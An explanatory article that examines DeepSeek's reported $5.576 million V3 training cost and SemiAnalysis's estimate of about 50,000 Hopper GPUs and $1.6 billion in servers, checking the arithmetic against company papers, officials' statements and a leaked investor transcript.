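# SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's hardware and total costs

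## What DeepSeek disclosed about its chips and training cost

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that releases its models for anyone to download. In December 2024 it put the computing cost of training one of them, DeepSeek-V3, at $5.576 million. That number, usually rounded to $6 million, shook technology markets in January 2025. On 31 January, Dylan Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and put the associated server spending at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. The dispute involves two separate questions, whether the $6 million leaves out most of the cost of making such a model and whether the count of 50,000 GPUs is right. DeepSeek's own documents largely answer the first question but contain very little information about the second.

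### The company and its chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 and that uses computer models to pick its trades. Yu (2023), who conducted Liang's first public interview in May 2023, reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the fund had reached 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) by 2021. Also in May 2023, High-Flyer gave the name DeepSeek to a new, separate organisation for building large models. Liang told Yu that the work had no direct connection with finance and that High-Flyer was one of its funders.

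Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once, connected in a cluster. The computing used is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.

High-Flyer bought Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021. The H100 is the full-strength version of Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Hopper. The US government barred the export of both to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, a Hopper chip with the H100's computing power for AI work but slower links between chips. The US government barred the H800 as well in October 2023, so Chinese companies had at most a year to buy it lawfully. Nvidia's next offer was the H20, a Hopper chip with much less computing power than the H100 but ample memory, which Chinese companies could still buy lawfully in January 2025. A count of Hopper GPUs therefore doesn't show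 how many are top-end training chips and how many are considerably weaker.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), describes how this export version is slower than the original chip. The links between GPUs in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, and the chip is slower at a very precise kind of arithmetic that AI training hardly uses.

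### The $5.576 million

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it routes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a small selection of sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion parameters per token. This is a large part of why the model was cheap to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost by stage. The last column below divides the hours by the 2,048 H800s in the cluster.

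| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328M | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238M | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010M | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M | 57 days |

In pre-training, the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens. During context extension, engineers trained it to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with the 4,000-token sequences used in pre-training. The batch sizes in the report imply that the extension covered about 126 billion tokens, under 1% of the pre-training total, but it took 4% of the hours because the work per token rises steeply with the length of the text. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, included transferring reasoning skills from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The table has no entry for making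 that model.

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and calculated the cost by multiplying the GPU hours by $2, its assumed market rent for an H800. The result is therefore neither a bill DeepSeek received nor the price of buying the chips. It includes some hardware cost, since rent has to cover the machines and electricity, but only for two months. The hours are more reliable than the dollar figure, which depends on the assumed rate. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

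This figure can be called the final-run cost, because it covers only the computing time in the training run that produced the released model. The total cost would include everything DeepSeek had to spend to be able to make the model, such as buying hardware, paying staff, gathering data and running experiments that failed. DeepSeek never presented the final-run cost as the total. Directly after giving the $5.576 million figure, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure covers only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what that part contributes.)

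The total cost of the excluded work is harder to estimate, but the documents allow an estimate for one item. Before committing V3 to FP8, an 8-bit number format that saves memory and time at some risk to accuracy, the engineers tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The larger had some 230 billion parameters, close to the earlier DeepSeek-V2. Zhao and colleagues put training at 155 billion operations per token for V2 and 250 billion for V3. At V3's speed, training the larger test model on a trillion tokens would take about 110,000 GPU-hours, or $220,000. A comparison needs at least two runs, one in FP8 and one in the ordinary 16-bit format, and the 16-bit run would be slower. Testing this one design decision therefore probably cost more than 8% as much as the final pre-training run, and V3 contains many such decisions.

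DeepSeek did economise on experiments. Zhao and colleagues say it tested each technique extensively on small models and tuned it briefly at large scale before combining everything in one full run, because exhaustive ablations at full size would have cost too much. But the costs of small experiments still add up. Liang told Yu in 2023 that copying a published model takes only a few attempts, while research needs "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", and so more computing power and better people.

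### Whether the run is physically plausible

Some readers doubted even the narrow figure. It is easy to check, because the size of the model and the amount of training text determine how much computation a training run needs.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count. That gives

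6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each H800 had to do about 340 trillion operations a second. The utilisation figures that Zhao and colleagues report imply a rated speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run needed roughly 35% of that speed. V3 did most of its heavy multiplication in FP8, which has twice the theoretical speed, so the run needed only about 17% of the FP8 maximum, and neither share strains the hardware.

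The rule of thumb gives a slightly low estimate because it leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. Using the 250 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give, instead of 222 billion, raises the required speed to about 385 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 39% of the 16-bit rating, which matches the speed they report measuring. They also report a throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. The agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but they rest on the company's measurements of its own machines.

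*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by engineers at NVIDIA, which makes the chips, reports running V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s at 1,412 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would need about 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek therefore claimed a slightly better speed, on chips with slower links, than NVIDIA reached more than a year later. That is a strong result but hardly a suspicious one. NVIDIA's team called its numbers a snapshot and expected to improve on them. But the benchmark forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which raises the measured speed, and its H100 setup relied on DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek had released.

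One might have expected slow links to make the H800 run fail. V3's experts sit on different servers, so every token has to travel to its experts and back at each layer, and NVIDIA's engineers estimate that in a design like this, unoptimised traffic can take up to 60% of training time. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which cut traffic over the slowest part of the network, and scheduled the work so that the GPUs calculate on one batch while data for another is in transit. DeepSeek published both methods, so other engineers can judge them without having to trust the cost figure.

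A theoretical estimate by Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, came close to DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, but partly by luck. Press applied general formulas for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, to V3's dimensions and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Assuming 300 trillion operations a second per GPU, Press converted this into about 2.5 million GPU-hours and called the agreement with the reported 2.8 million "remarkably good". (Press's dollar figure is only $2.9 million because it assumes that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, a little over $1 an hour.) But Press inflated the total by assuming that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, when DeepSeek used 4,000. Press also counted a multiplication plus an addition as one operation, while chip ratings count two, and this partly offset the first error. Correcting both gives about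 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches DeepSeek's own count per token almost exactly. At Press's 300 trillion a second, that would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, so the reported hours require the higher speed that DeepSeek says it achieved and that NVIDIA's engineers nearly matched. Press's conclusion that V3 obeys the same scaling laws as other models still holds.

All these calculations assume that DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anyone can count the model's parameters, because its weights are public, but nobody outside the company can check the number of tokens, and training on twice as many would have taken twice as many hours. The calculations also can't reveal whether DeepSeek abandoned an earlier attempt. DeepSeek says that the run never suffered an irrecoverable failure and never had to return to an earlier saved state, which is believable, but the only evidence is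 DeepSeek's own statement. The calculations do show that 2,048 H800s could have trained this model in two months.

### The clusters High-Flyer already had

High-Flyer had spent far more than $6 million on hardware long before V3. Liang told Yu that the growth was gradual, from a single card to 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and then 10,000. He attributed it mostly to curiosity and said that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. Yu writes in the introduction to the interview that the first large cluster, Firefly I, had about 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, and that Firefly II followed two years later with about 10,000 A100s, for about 1 billion yuan.

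A technical paper supports the larger of these claims. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s built in 2021, with about 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each and nearly 200 more servers for storage. Liang co-wrote the paper, so this is again the company's own account, but it seems unlikely to be invented because it includes details such as the wiring diagram and the number of switches.

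The paper also describes how High-Flyer kept its hardware costs down. Instead of buying Nvidia's ready-made DGX servers, High-Flyer built its own around a plainer version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot. An and colleagues report that these servers reached about 83% of the DGX's speed at 60% of its price. The network needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a DGX cluster of the same size, and the whole system cost about half as much. An estimate that uses list prices for DeepSeek's machines could therefore be too high, although the savings on the A100 may not have carried over to the H800.

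Running costs were low too, according to Liang, who put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's price per year. The Fire-Flyer paper lists each server's power draw as about 2,500 watts, so 1,250 servers would use about 27 million kilowatt-hours a year. Assuming an ordinary price of half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 14 million yuan, or 1.4% of the hardware's billion-yuan price. Cooling and repairs would add to that, so Liang's figure was somewhat low. It also excluded wages, which he said were not low.

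The billion yuan spent on the A100 cluster was about $155 million at the 2021 exchange rate, nearly 28 times the cost of V3's final training run. A newcomer with $6 million could not have done what DeepSeek did, given that spending and the years of practice V3's developers had on one of the larger private clusters in China. The cluster is not evidence for or against SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper GPUs, because the A100 is not a Hopper chip.

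### No list of Hoppers

DeepSeek has not published how many Hopper GPUs it has. It has at least the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, and its papers only hint at how many more it might have. For example, DeepSeek also served users on H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the smallest unit for reading users' prompts takes 32 GPUs, and the smallest for writing the answers takes 320. A popular service needs many such units, and DeepSeek would need them in addition to the training cluster whenever it trained and served at the same time. The report does not give the number of units.

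Another detail suggests a smaller stock. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they deployed just over two thousand. If DeepSeek had owned 16,384 H800s, it would have had good reason to connect them, so this is some evidence against a very large stock of that chip. But it concerns only one network, and DeepSeek could also have had H20s bought later, H100s in another building or GPUs rented from a cloud provider. SemiAnalysis wrote of GPUs to which DeepSeek "had access", which is a looser test than ownership.

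The closest thing to a total is from July 2026. According to a Serbian news item, *DeepSeek* (2026), Liang said the company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. The figure is secondhand and dates from eighteen months after the dispute. Because it converts everything into H100s, it does not show how many chips of each kind the company had.

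## How SemiAnalysis reached 50,000 GPUs and $1.6 billion

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) breaks its estimate of 50,000 Hopper GPUs down by chip type but gives little evidence for it. Readers can still reconstruct most of the arithmetic, including the $1.6 billion for servers, and doing so reveals several errors that others repeated along with the figures.

### What the firm sells

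Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which was still a one-man business in 2020, according to the company's profile *Dylan Patel*. The firm publishes a partly free newsletter and sells large datasets on the AI supply chain to chip companies, cloud providers and investors. It lists fourteen of these datasets, which it calls "institutional models" and does not include in a newsletter subscription.

The free part of *DeepSeek Debates* gives the GPU counts and dollar figures, while the paid part covers pricing, profit margins and export controls. Patel and colleagues write that the lag in export controls is key to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster, but they leave the explanation to the paid part. For more detail on the GPUs, they refer readers to their Accelerator Model, which costs extra.

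SemiAnalysis describes its method on the product page for its *Accelerator & HBM Model*. (HBM is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.) For each type of chip, analysts use orders for silicon wafers, bookings at chip-packaging plants, and memory makers' production plans to work out how many chips manufacturers could make. They also track how many chips shipped each quarter, reconcile the two counts, and estimate how many chips each of more than 60 large buyers holds. An earlier version of the page, titled *Accelerator Industry Model*, already offered estimates for individual buyers in May 2024. The current page does not name DeepSeek or High-Flyer as a buyer, although its categories include startups and Chinese cloud companies.

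### The chips

Patel and colleagues give about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, so the remaining 30,000 of the 50,000 Hoppers would be H20s. The German technology site heise online, in *DeepSeek*, reported the H20 figure directly and added High-Flyer's older A100s, for a total of 60,000 chips. The last column below shows how much of this DeepSeek and High-Flyer have themselves documented.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Documented by the companies |
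|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 2,048 |
| H100 | 10,000 | none |
| H20 | 30,000 | none |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | 2,048 |
| All chips | 60,000 | about 12,000 |

It is unclear whether the H20s had arrived. Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek "has access to" the H800s and H100s and that "furthermore they have orders for many more H20's". That could mean DeepSeek had some H20s and was waiting for others, or that all 30,000 were still on order. If all were on order, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Hoppers at the end of January 2025, and the 50,000 figure included chips DeepSeek did not yet have. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called the H20s "additional purchases", which fits either reading, and heise counted them as chips DeepSeek could already use.

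This makes only a modest difference for training. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the rating of the H100 and H800. So 30,000 H20s have about as much raw computing power as 4,500 H100s, and the whole stock of 50,000 Hoppers has about as much as 24,500. Removing every H20 would cut the number of chips by 60% but the computing power by only 18%. Losing the H20s would matter more for serving users, which depends heavily on memory. Patel and colleagues note that the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100 and that DeepSeek benefits from this.

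The H100s matter much more because they make up about 40% of the computing power in the estimate. They are also the hardest to account for because of the 2022 export ban. According to heise, SemiAnalysis traced them to grey-market resellers outside Nvidia's authorised channels.

Patel and colleagues also write that DeepSeek shares all these GPUs with High-Flyer, a hedge fund, that the GPUs are in more than one location, and that the two companies use them for trading, inference (running a finished model for users), training and research. The server spending they attribute to DeepSeek is therefore the spending of both companies. They do not estimate how the companies divide the GPUs.

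The free part of the post gives two hints about the evidence. First, DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to "10,000s" of GPUs without usage limits. If that means tens of thousands, DeepSeek must have had more than the A100 cluster, but advertisements written to attract engineers are not a reliable count. Second, DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing it used for R1, its reasoning model. Patel and colleagues think it withheld the figure because it would have revealed more GPUs than DeepSeek's public account suggested. That is possible, but companies often withhold such figures, and DeepSeek might have done so whether it had 10,000 Hoppers or 50,000.

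### The $1.6 billion

The $1.6 billion is server capital expenditure, the one-off price of buying the machines. It includes the A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed, though many reports paired the figure with the 50,000 Hoppers, as Tom's Hardware did in its headline. Dividing the $1.6 billion by all 60,000 chips gives about $27,000 per GPU, including its share of the server.

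Early reports of the post give different totals for server capex. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary that reproduces the post's opening paragraph, gives about $1.3 billion, as does Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek*. Tom's Hardware reported $1.6 billion, the figure now in the post. SemiAnalysis therefore probably published $1.3 billion first and changed it within days, but the early reports are the only evidence of this because the free part of the post has no correction notice. Both reports that give $1.3 billion also give about 50,000 Hoppers, so any change affected only the price.

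A rough calculation suggests that about half of the $1.6 billion is for H20s, which DeepSeek may have ordered but not yet received. High-Flyer reportedly paid about $155 million for the A100s, which would leave a little over $1.4 billion for the Hoppers. If each H800 and H100 cost $30,000, including its share of a server, those two types would account for $600 million of that, and the H20s for more than $800 million.

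Patel and colleagues were more confident of a much lower figure. They write that they are "confident" that DeepSeek's GPU investments exceed $500 million, and later that its hardware spending over the company's history is "well higher" than that. CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) turned this minimum into a maximum in its headline, although the article quotes the phrase correctly. The post does not explain how the $500 million relates to the $1.6 billion. The lower figure may cover only chips, not servers, and leave out the H20s. At the prices assumed above, servers for the A100s, H800s and H100s would cost about $750 million. If the GPUs made up two-thirds of that, they would cost about $500 million.

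### The $944 million

The other money figure, $944 million, is for operating the clusters. The label on the table indicates four years of ownership, which gives these yearly costs:

- Operation: $944 million ÷ 4 = $236 million
- Purchase and operation together: ($1,600 million + $944 million) ÷ 4 = $636 million

The $636 million is the annual total cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price over the machines' service life and adds the cost of running them. It comes to $10,600 per GPU, or about $1.21 an hour if every GPU runs day and night. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour per GPU when it priced V3's training run. The two hourly figures are compatible because rent also has to cover the owner's profit and idle hours, and SemiAnalysis's average includes older and weaker chips.

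The $944 million is mostly a projection because it covers four years of operating costs. DeepSeek cannot have spent all of it by January 2025, though Tom's Hardware reported it as money already spent. Nvidia only started selling the H800 after October 2022, and Patel and colleagues date the production of more than a million H20s to the nine months before their post. The operating costs are also separate from the purchase price, so Deccan Herald was wrong to write that much of the capital expenditure went on operating and maintaining the clusters.

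An operating cost of $236 million a year is about 15% of the purchase price. But in his 2023 interview with Yu, Liang put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's price per year, which would be $16 million on $1.6 billion of servers.

Electricity explains only a small part of the gap. An eight-GPU Hopper server draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so 50,000 Hoppers and the A100 cluster together would draw less than 70 megawatts. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, running them at that level all year would cost about $40 million. That is 2.5% of the purchase price, so Liang's 1% looks too low for Hoppers. But it is only about a sixth of the annual operating cost that SemiAnalysis estimates, which leaves $196 million for other expenses.

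The $944 million probably includes data-centre space, cooling, repairs and the technicians who keep the machines running. According to heise, the figures exclude the salaries of the development teams. SemiAnalysis's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, an October 2024 guide to building and running GPU clusters as a business, covers costs of this kind. If SemiAnalysis applied the same categories to DeepSeek, the $944 million includes something like a market rent for the building. Liang's 1% covered only electricity and maintenance, for a company that runs its own data centres. The two figures measure different things, so Liang's doesn't show that SemiAnalysis's is wrong. But SemiAnalysis's figure relies on general assumptions about what a fleet of this size would cost, and the free part of the post cites no DeepSeek bills or contracts.

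### Earlier and later versions of the estimate

Patel had been giving the 50,000 figure for about two months before the post. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, wrote on 27 January 2025 that Patel had tweeted in November 2024 that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". It guessed that this tweet was the source of a claim by Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. In late 2024, before V3 came out, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *DeepSeek*, a translated interview with Liang. Its introduction gives more than 50,000 Hoppers as Patel's "best guess".

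Patel gave the estimate in November, before DeepSeek published the $6 million figure in December, so it wasn't a reply to that figure. This counts in its favour, since there was no market panic to answer at the time. But the total was public before the breakdown, and it hardly changed from "over" 50,000 in November to "around" 50,000 in January, even though DeepSeek was supposedly ordering tens of thousands of H20s in that period.

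Soon after the post, Patel explained the reasoning more fully on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). He said that DeepSeek obviously has more GPUs than the roughly 2,000 that trained V3, that High-Flyer was very profitable and kept acquiring them, and that "some of the research that we've found" led SemiAnalysis to believe that the total was closer to 50,000. High-Flyer could afford a large purchase, and a company that trains models, serves users and runs experiments plainly needs more than 2,000 GPUs. But neither point is evidence for 50,000 over 20,000. The specific number depends on the research, which Patel did not describe.

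In July 2025, SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), which examined why users were leaving DeepSeek's own service for other companies that ran its models. The free part of the article neither repeats nor revises the GPU count. It describes DeepSeek as having "limited inference compute resources" and says that users waited many seconds for a reply and could submit only fairly short texts. This is a little surprising for a company with 30,000 H20s, a chip well suited to serving users. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that DeepSeek chose to serve the public with as little computing as possible and keep the rest for research. That would explain why a company with a large fleet offered slow service, but so would a small fleet.

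In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. SemiAnalysis lists a post from 21 October 2026 by Bryan Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, on DeepSeek's support for those chips. Any newer estimate of DeepSeek's computing power would have to count Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

### What a private supply model can establish

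SemiAnalysis's method works best for estimating total production. The supply of wafers, packaging and memory limits how many chips Nvidia can ship, so an analyst who knows those quantities can estimate with some confidence how many H20s exist. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 30,000 H20s were less than 3% of nine months' production, so DeepSeek could easily have bought that many. But because that share is so small, an error about DeepSeek would be hard to notice. If the analysts attributed 30,000 H20s to DeepSeek that went to another Chinese company, their totals for supply and demand would still match.

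Grey-market chips are even harder to trace. When a reseller moves H100s into China, a count of Nvidia's shipments by customer shows only the first buyer. To attribute 10,000 H100s to High-Flyer, SemiAnalysis would have needed information from further down the supply chain, perhaps from a reseller or a server maker. It may well have had such a source, since tracking the supply chain is its business, and protecting that source would be a good reason not to publish the evidence. Without that evidence, readers have to rely on the firm's track record.

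SemiAnalysis's estimates are easier to test for large customers than for DeepSeek. A cloud company that subscribes to the Accelerator Model can compare the estimate of its own purchases with its books, and would presumably stop paying if they differed widely. Only DeepSeek and High-Flyer could check the estimate of 50,000 Hoppers against their own records.

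## Testimony and checks on the GPU count

On 23 January 2025, eight days before SemiAnalysis published its breakdown, Alexandr Wang made a bigger claim about DeepSeek's hardware. Wang ran Scale AI, which sells training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) quotes him telling CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". Wang added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (Newsio, 2025) places the interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the remark, which spread the claim but added no evidence.

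Wang and SemiAnalysis both give a figure of 50,000 GPUs, but Patel and colleagues point out that their 50,000 Hoppers are "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". If each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, SemiAnalysis's mix of chips has the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, half of Wang's figure. All of Wang's chips would have reached China in spite of the export ban, compared with a fifth of SemiAnalysis's.

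### One estimate, several speakers

Wang gave no source. Stratechery's guess that he was repeating Patel's tweet about Hoppers seems more plausible because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, admitted to misreporting Hoppers as H100s himself. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei corrects his earlier statements in interviews that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's". He attributes the claim that the chips were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s to SemiAnalysis and says that "we can't be certain it is true".

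Amodei therefore adds a judgement of scale rather than a second source for the count. He put the cost of such a fleet at about $1 billion and guessed that it was within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies had. Because he runs a competing lab, he knows roughly how many chips this work takes, and he evidently found 50,000 believable. That doesn't confirm the number, and he was also arguing for stricter export controls in the same essay.

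People who doubted that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hoppers had no more evidence than those who believed it. NSDPI's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, calls the reports of 50,000 Hoppers "unsubstantiated" and the number of H800s "unknown". This fairly describes the public evidence in February 2025, but it appears in a footnote, and the institute did not investigate the count. The report is also unreliable on hardware, since it says V3 ran mainly on A100s, while DeepSeek's own paper describes training on H800s.

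### US officials and Nvidia

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s (Taipei Times, 2025). A longer version of the Reuters story, Air Freight News' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, cites three other unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number.

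These sources may be independent of SemiAnalysis, since they contradicted the best-known figure. They are the best outside support for SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepSeek had some H100s, but they give little support to the figure of 10,000, because "far fewer than 50,000" could equally mean 1,000 or 20,000.

The official's word "access" is also ambiguous, because some of the "large volumes" might have been rented chips outside China. The same official said that DeepSeek was trying to use US chips remotely, in data centres in Southeast Asia. Reuters noted that Chinese companies could still lawfully use restricted chips in this way. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had successfully evaded export controls.

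Nvidia replied, "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". In January it had described DeepSeek's advances as "fully export control compliant", as Amodei notes. Nvidia has customer records that outsiders lack, but they would not cover chips resold after the first sale, and the company had an obvious interest in denying that its products had got past the controls. Nvidia also addressed only the chips DeepSeek used, and did not say how many H800s DeepSeek had or whether DeepSeek owned any H100s.

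In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about documents it had obtained from Nvidia, which show that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. The committee quotes an internal report that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia's staff probably copied that clause from the abstract of DeepSeek's own technical report, where it appears word for word, so it is probably not independent confirmation of the figure. The letter does not give a total for DeepSeek's chips.

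Later allegations concern Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim that DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips to develop a new model. A senior US official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Neither claim is evidence of how many Hoppers DeepSeek had in January 2025.

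### Could High-Flyer have paid for it?

Another check on the estimate is whether DeepSeek's backers could afford the hardware. DeepSeek had no outside investors before 2026, so High-Flyer or its owners had to pay for the chips. By late 2024 High-Flyer managed about $8 billion, roughly half of its 2021 peak, and most of that money belonged to clients. The objection to the estimate is that the fees on a fund of this size could not cover $1.6 billion of servers.

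Hedge funds commonly charge about 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. On $8 billion, with a return of 10%, that would be:

- Management fee: 2% × $8 billion = $160 million
- Performance fee: 20% × $800 million = $160 million

The fees total $320 million a year before wages and tax, so it would take five years to collect $1.6 billion. High-Flyer's actual terms and returns may have been different, but even double the profits would not have covered the full amount in the roughly two years it had to buy most of the chips.

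The objection is weaker for the H800s and H100s, the part of the fleet that matters most. High-Flyer had paid for the A100s in 2021, when the firm was larger, and it may not yet have paid for the H20s, which make up about half of the $1.6 billion. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s would cost $600 million, or nearly two years of gross fees on the assumptions above. That would be hard but possible to pay, especially if the owners had savings from the boom years.

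Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, and that Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion. His contribution is nearly twice SemiAnalysis's figure for the servers, which makes the funding objection less persuasive. But it doesn't show that he had such sums in 2023 and 2024, when High-Flyer would have had to buy the H800s. It shows what he could raise in May 2026, after DeepSeek had become famous and worth tens of billions of dollars, and he might have earned or borrowed much of it since January 2025.

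### The chips that served DeepSeek's users

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek also described the system that served V3 and R1 to the public and gave figures for one day at the end of February. The service used about 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak. Each server had eight H800s, for a total of about 1,800 on average and 2,224 at the peak. The peak was slightly more than the 2,048 H800s used to train V3.

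This is only a minimum for the whole stock, because it leaves out any chips that DeepSeek was using for research or High-Flyer for trading. The two numbers can't safely be added, because some of the machines that served users may also have trained V3. DeepSeek said it moved servers from the public service to research and training at night, when demand fell. It had at least 4,272 H800s if the two groups were entirely separate, and at least 2,224 if they overlapped fully.

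The type of chip is more informative than the number. DeepSeek wrote that it served both models entirely on H800s. H20s have ample memory, so a company with 30,000 of them would have had good reason to serve users on those and keep the H800s for research. Most likely, few of the H20s in SemiAnalysis's estimate had arrived by then, which fits the description of them as "orders".

### What Liang told investors

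The most direct evidence about the fleet comes from a leaked transcript of Liang speaking to investors behind closed doors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026. Feng (2026) reported in *Low profile, high AI ambition* that the transcript spread on Chinese social media in July and that DeepSeek did not confirm it was genuine.

In Gelonghui's version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), Liang complained that DeepSeek did not have many GPUs and put the stock at about 20,000 "H等效" ("H-equivalent"). He said most of these had arrived in the previous month or two, and many more machines were still to come. He added that DeepSeek's total computing power had been fairly small the previous year and was now expanding very aggressively, almost entirely with Nvidia machines.

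Liang said "H", not "H100". Zhang, who reported on minutes of the meeting, wrote "H-series". Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* and the Serbian report described the GPUs as H100s, which is a reasonable interpretation of what Liang said.

Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), whose title describes the text as coming from a WeChat group, warns that its editors worked from a PDF and had no recording to check it against. Speech-recognition software had transcribed the meeting and AI had then tidied the transcript without separating the speakers, and Huxiu cautions that names and numbers may be wrong. Gelonghui's version labels the speakers and blanks out the name of a competitor that Huxiu prints, so someone edited the text further. All these reports probably go back to the same leak, so they count as one source.

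A transcription error is still unlikely to explain the key passage. Liang gives the figure 20,000 twice within a few sentences, and the remarks about a small stock in the previous year and rapid expansion in 2026 fit the recent deliveries. If the transcript is genuine, Liang probably meant what the passage appears to say.

### Comparing the two fleets

Liang's figure suggests that DeepSeek had far fewer chips in January 2025 than SemiAnalysis estimated, even though 20,000 is not far below 24,500. His figure is for sixteen months later, and most of the chips it counts were new, so fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents were in place before the spring of 2026. Unless DeepSeek got rid of chips in the meantime, it had no more than that in January 2025, and fewer still if it bought any during 2025.

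| Claim | Date it refers to | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, 50,000 H100s | January 2025 | 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 50,000 mixed Hoppers | January 2025 | about 24,500 |
| DeepSeek, H800s serving users at the peak | February 2025 | at least 2,224 |
| Liang, stock before the recent deliveries | early 2026 | under 10,000 |
| Liang, whole stock | May 2026 | about 20,000 |

On this reading, the stock in January 2025 was between about 2,200 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% to 41% of SemiAnalysis's estimate. If Liang was also counting the old A100s, Hoppers made up less of that total. Nvidia rates an A100 at about a third of an H100, so 10,000 A100s would account for more than 3,000 H100-equivalents.

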